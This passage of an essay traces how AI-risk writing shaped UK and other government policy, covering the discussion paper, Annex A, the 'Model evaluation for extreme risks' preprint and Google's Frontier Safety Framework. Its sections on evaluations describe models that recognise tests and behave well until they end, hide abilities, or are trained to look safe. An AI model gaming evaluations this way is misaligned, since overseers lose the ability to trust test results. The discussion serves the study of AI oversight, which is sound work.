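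The notes also show that an idea can reach a government without the text that made it popular. The discussion paper warns that competing developers may spend too little on safety, which is the overview's argument about an AI race, but it cites other work, including a 2016 journal article that models such a race mathematically. It also describes the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, an example the overview uses too, but cites the original experiment. The lack of a citation to the overview therefore doesn't show that its arguments were absent from the discussion, because officials had other sources for them.

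### How the government reported disagreement

The discussion paper calls the risk of losing control "controversial" and "hotly disputed". It reports that many experts think this is very unlikely, while many others think a permanent and catastrophic loss of control is a real possibility.

The government's evidence about these opinions is thin on both sides. It cites one sceptical source twice, a Scientific American opinion article in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. It cites a news article about Stuart Russell for the view that loss of control is the default outcome. These sources show that researchers disagree, but not how many take each side.

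The government is more careful about forecasts of human-level AI. It cites three surveys of researchers, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents, and gives their response rates of 17 to 20 percent. It also mentions that critics had questioned the largest survey, partly because so few people replied.

The government also quotes the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, to show that many experts were worried. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The discussion paper points out that the signatories included more than 100 AI professors and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

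The statement contains no argument, mechanism or probability, so a referee would have had almost nothing to check. It is good evidence that prominent people considered the risk serious, but they may have had quite different reasons. Someone persuaded by Carlsmith could sign it, and so could someone who mainly feared engineered pandemics. The notes to the main British paper cite this signed statement from Hendrycks's organisation, but not the long paper that sets out the organisation's reasons.

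### What the expert panel did

Eight experts commented on the discussion paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about exaggerated claims for AI. The government also cites several panel members' work on more immediate problems, such as bias.

Some panel members had written texts that the government used. Bengio and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano co-wrote "Model evaluation for extreme risks", and Christiano had also written "What Failure Looks Like". The government therefore had expert readers who knew the material well but were not independent judges of it.

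The UK government says that the experts "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper doesn't represent their views. It doesn't represent government policy either. The panel's role was close to commissioned review, except that its comments don't appear alongside the paper as the reviews of Carlsmith's report do. Readers can't tell whether any expert objected to the passage that cites Carlsmith.

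### The overview in Annex A

The overview appears in a longer companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, prepared it with help from more than 50 experts. The paper acknowledges that many of its references are "necessarily" preprints because the subject is changing so quickly.

The annex cites the overview for the claim that people have proposed several broad ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. It describes three:

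- A capable AI pursues a goal in a way that harms people and avoids correction.
- Competition leaves one company's model in control of many important systems, which then fail.
- People come to depend on AI systems that they don't fully understand and can no longer do without.

The overview discusses all three dangers but divides them differently. The other sources are a preprint on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk and a post on the forum LessWrong. These sources adequately support the claim that such proposals exist, but they would be much weaker support for a claim that any of the proposals was likely, which the annex doesn't make.

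This citation is easy to misread because of a numbering error in the online version, where the note numbers in this part of the text run one ahead of the reference list. If the numbers are taken literally, the annex cites the overview for the worry that existential risk draws attention away from more immediate problems, which is almost the opposite of what the overview argues. The neighbouring references make the intended match fairly clear. For instance, an article on safely interrupting AI systems fits a later passage about switching them off.

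The annex concludes that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, although many experts consider it very unlikely. This is a weak conclusion, since governments sensibly ignore many things they can't rule out. The description of the experts' view is also ambiguous. The summary reports that many see the threat as "highly unlikely", which means a 10 to 20 percent chance on a scale reproduced in the annex. On that reading, the sceptics would consider the threat more likely than Carlsmith did when he wrote his report. The officials probably meant the phrase in its everyday sense, especially as the main text refers to "very low likelihood".

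### A proposal that governments could test

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), the preprint the government cited on the limits of testing, had a more practical influence than any of the seven main texts. It proposed ways to find out whether a particular AI model is dangerous. Its 21 authors came from 12 institutions, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the universities of Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto. They included Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report.

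Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risks by the scale of harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They also cite Carlsmith's example of people, governments and other human-led organisations losing power on a wide scale. Most of these harms would fall far short of extinction, so readers could support the proposal without accepting that AI poses an existential risk.

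In the preprint, Shevlane and colleagues recommend two kinds of test. One of these, the dangerous-capability evaluation, measures whether a model could cause extreme harm. They list nine abilities to look for, including hacking, deception, helping people acquire weapons, and escaping onto other computers. To measure manipulation, for example, DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word. The Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread by themselves.

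An alignment evaluation measures whether a model would use such abilities harmfully, which is much harder to test. A model may produce text saying it doesn't mind being switched off, but that is little evidence of what it would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest testing models in many situations, including traps designed to elicit misbehavior, and examining their internal workings.

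They also propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone might misuse it or that it might be misaligned. This lets officials avoid one of the hardest questions in Carlsmith's argument, whether AI systems will seek power at all. Officials can first ask what a model is able to do, which they can partly measure, and demand stronger safeguards if its abilities are alarming.

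Developers would run the tests before, during and after training, and bad results could delay training or release. Shevlane and colleagues advise governments to track dangerous abilities, invest in outside evaluators, require audits of highly capable systems, and state in regulation that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks.

### What the tests can miss

A model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. It might also have abilities that nobody has found yet. Many months after GPT-3 appeared, for example, researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safer, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.

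Shevlane and colleagues warn that even if developers test honestly, repeatedly abandoning training methods whose models fail the tests may lead them to favour methods that produce models good at appearing safe. Müller and colleagues later made a similar argument about breeding AI.

The proposal also leaves out structural risks, which depend mainly on how AI interacts with the economy and society. The production web in *TASRA*, for example, could cause harm even if every model passed every test. A government that relied on model evaluations would therefore be better prepared for the risks in Carlsmith's report than for those in *ARCHES* and *TASRA*.

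"Model evaluation for extreme risks" circulated as an arXiv preprint and doesn't appear to have a peer-reviewed version. Its authors thank 22 people for comments and discussions, as well as the participants in two events in February 2023. Google DeepMind announced the preprint on its website in Shevlane (2023), *An early warning system for novel AI risks*.

### From the preprint to institutes and companies

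Five days before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine practices that AI companies might adopt. One was to test models for dangerous capabilities and for "controllability issues", which it equates with alignment problems. It recommended testing before, during and after training, and giving outside evaluators access before release.

These recommendations closely resemble those of Shevlane and colleagues, but the document's notes don't cite their preprint. The document thanks the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, all of which had researchers who co-wrote the preprint. The preprint therefore probably influenced the document, but this is an inference. British officials could also have found the idea in leading companies' promises to test their models, which were part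 of the voluntary commitments that the American government announced in July 2023.

The discussion paper's link to the AI Safety Institute, the British government's new testing body, is better documented. The institute refers to the paper's three areas of risk when explaining its approach to evaluations. Jade Leung, one of the preprint's 21 authors, joined the institute in October 2023, and the institute announced the following year that she had become its chief technology officer. It is now called the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests leading systems before and after their release.

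The preprint's influence is easiest to trace in a company's policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, links to DeepMind's announcement of the preprint and cites the British list of emerging processes. Farquhar and Lewis Ho, who both co-wrote the preprint, helped develop the framework, and Google thanks Shevlane for contributing.

The framework turns the general proposal into a procedure. Google defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. One is the ability to help someone without expertise develop a known biological threat. Google planned "early warning" tests, designed so that a model would pass them before reaching such a level. It aimed to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective compute (the measure Aschenbrenner uses) and after every three months of further training. If a model passed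 the tests before suitable safeguards were ready, Google would pause the model's development or release, or take other precautions.

The first version adopted more of the preprint's work on capabilities than on alignment. It covered the misuse of AI for biological attacks, cyberattacks, autonomous activity and AI research, but mostly left protection against misaligned AI for future versions. As of the 2025 update, Google DeepMind still described early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment.

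The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) reports that regulatory proposals in the European Union, Britain and the United States were all incorporating evaluations of this kind. The idea had spread widely, though some governments may have got it from sources other than Shevlane and colleagues.

### The International AI Safety Report

After the summit, governments also backed a regular review of the scientific evidence. This became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

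The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that not all its sources have passed peer review, because the field changes quickly. It relies instead on other signs of quality, such as whether a source engages with earlier research, answers objections fairly and explains the limits of its methods. The 2025 edition's reference list puts an asterisk beside work published by AI companies and beside preprints with at least half their authors at such companies.

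These standards distinguish between unreviewed texts much better than a simple rule for or against preprints. Carlsmith's report would do well because he discusses objections at length and explains how uncertain his figures are. *Situational Awareness*, which lists "SF-gossip" among its sources, would do badly. But someone still has to apply the standards, and a reader can't tell from a reference list how closely the writers examined each source.

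About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated experts to an advisory panel for the report. The panel commented on the text, but the independent experts who wrote it kept full control over its content. The process resembles the British government's consultation of eight experts, on a much larger scale. It differs from journal review because the panel could not reject the report.

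### Testimony, lobbying and personal contact

Authors can influence governments through testimony as well as through their texts. In July 2023, Bengio and Russell testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee. The British discussion paper cites Bengio's testimony when it warns that someone could deliberately give an AI a harmful goal, such as self-preservation. Russell had co-written *TASRA* a month earlier, but his appearance doesn't show that any senator read it. Senators could have invited him because he was a leading computer scientist.

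Lobbying can also bring a text's ideas to governments. In California, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a political organisation linked to Hendrycks's centre, co-sponsored a 2024 bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. The bill shared aims with the overview's recommendations, including making developers answerable for the damage their models cause. Legislators could support it after meeting its sponsors or receiving a constituent's letter, without having read the overview.

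Personal contact is even harder to trace. Geoffrey Hinton, the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Shahar Avin were among those who advised on Annex A. Avin had helped write both the 2018 report on malicious use and the preprint on model evaluation. The annex names these advisers but doesn't record who suggested which idea. Vance's remark that he had read "AI 2027" is unusual because it identifies both the reader and the text.

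A citation is therefore stronger evidence that officials used a text than a meeting with its author is. But it can understate the text's influence if the ideas reached officials through a witness, a lobbyist or a colleague, and overstate it if an official added the reference after the argument was written.

### Should governments rely on speculative texts?

The annex accepts part of Bender and Hanna's objection about present harms and says that neglecting clear, near-term risks for the sake of unpredictable ones would be inefficient. But it argues that work on each kind of risk can support work on the other, because governments can learn from present harms which protections work. The UK government similarly describes discrimination by biased models as a kind of alignment problem, because the developers didn't intend it.

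That reply works well for measures that serve both purposes, such as outside testing, but less well when staff or money have to go to one or the other. For example, testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does nothing for someone denied a loan by a biased program.

The influence of AI companies is another concern. The annex notes that many of the experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that companies benefit when investors believe their models are powerful. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the companies helped design the tests they would later have to pass. But few people outside these companies had the access or experience to design such tests in 2023, and the paper also asked governments to require independent audits. That makes the proposal less self-serving, though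 governments still have a reason to employ evaluators who don't depend on the companies.

Critics also argue that nobody can independently test claims about systems that don't exist. The Government Office for Science responded by writing five scenarios for 2030. In one, a company releases what it calls AGI, and evaluators can't tell whether the system is hiding its abilities. In another, AI disappoints its investors and most people barely notice it. The annex stresses that these are not predictions. Officials are meant to check whether a policy would still make sense in each scenario, without having to believe any particular one.

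The office left out any future in which AI turned out largely well, because it wanted to test policies against difficult conditions. This biases the method, making it easier to see where a policy is too weak than where it is unnecessary.

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. The discussion paper mainly concludes that AI risks need more research, and a plausible argument from an unreviewed report may be enough to justify that. Requiring companies to test their models costs more, but the tests also produce evidence that the original argument lacked. Banning a type of model or nationalising AI research, which Aschenbrenner expected the United States to do, would be a far more serious mistake if the argument turned out to be wrong. Before taking either step, officials would need to know how likely the danger is and how much the measure would reduce it, but the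 discussion paper and its annex estimate neither.
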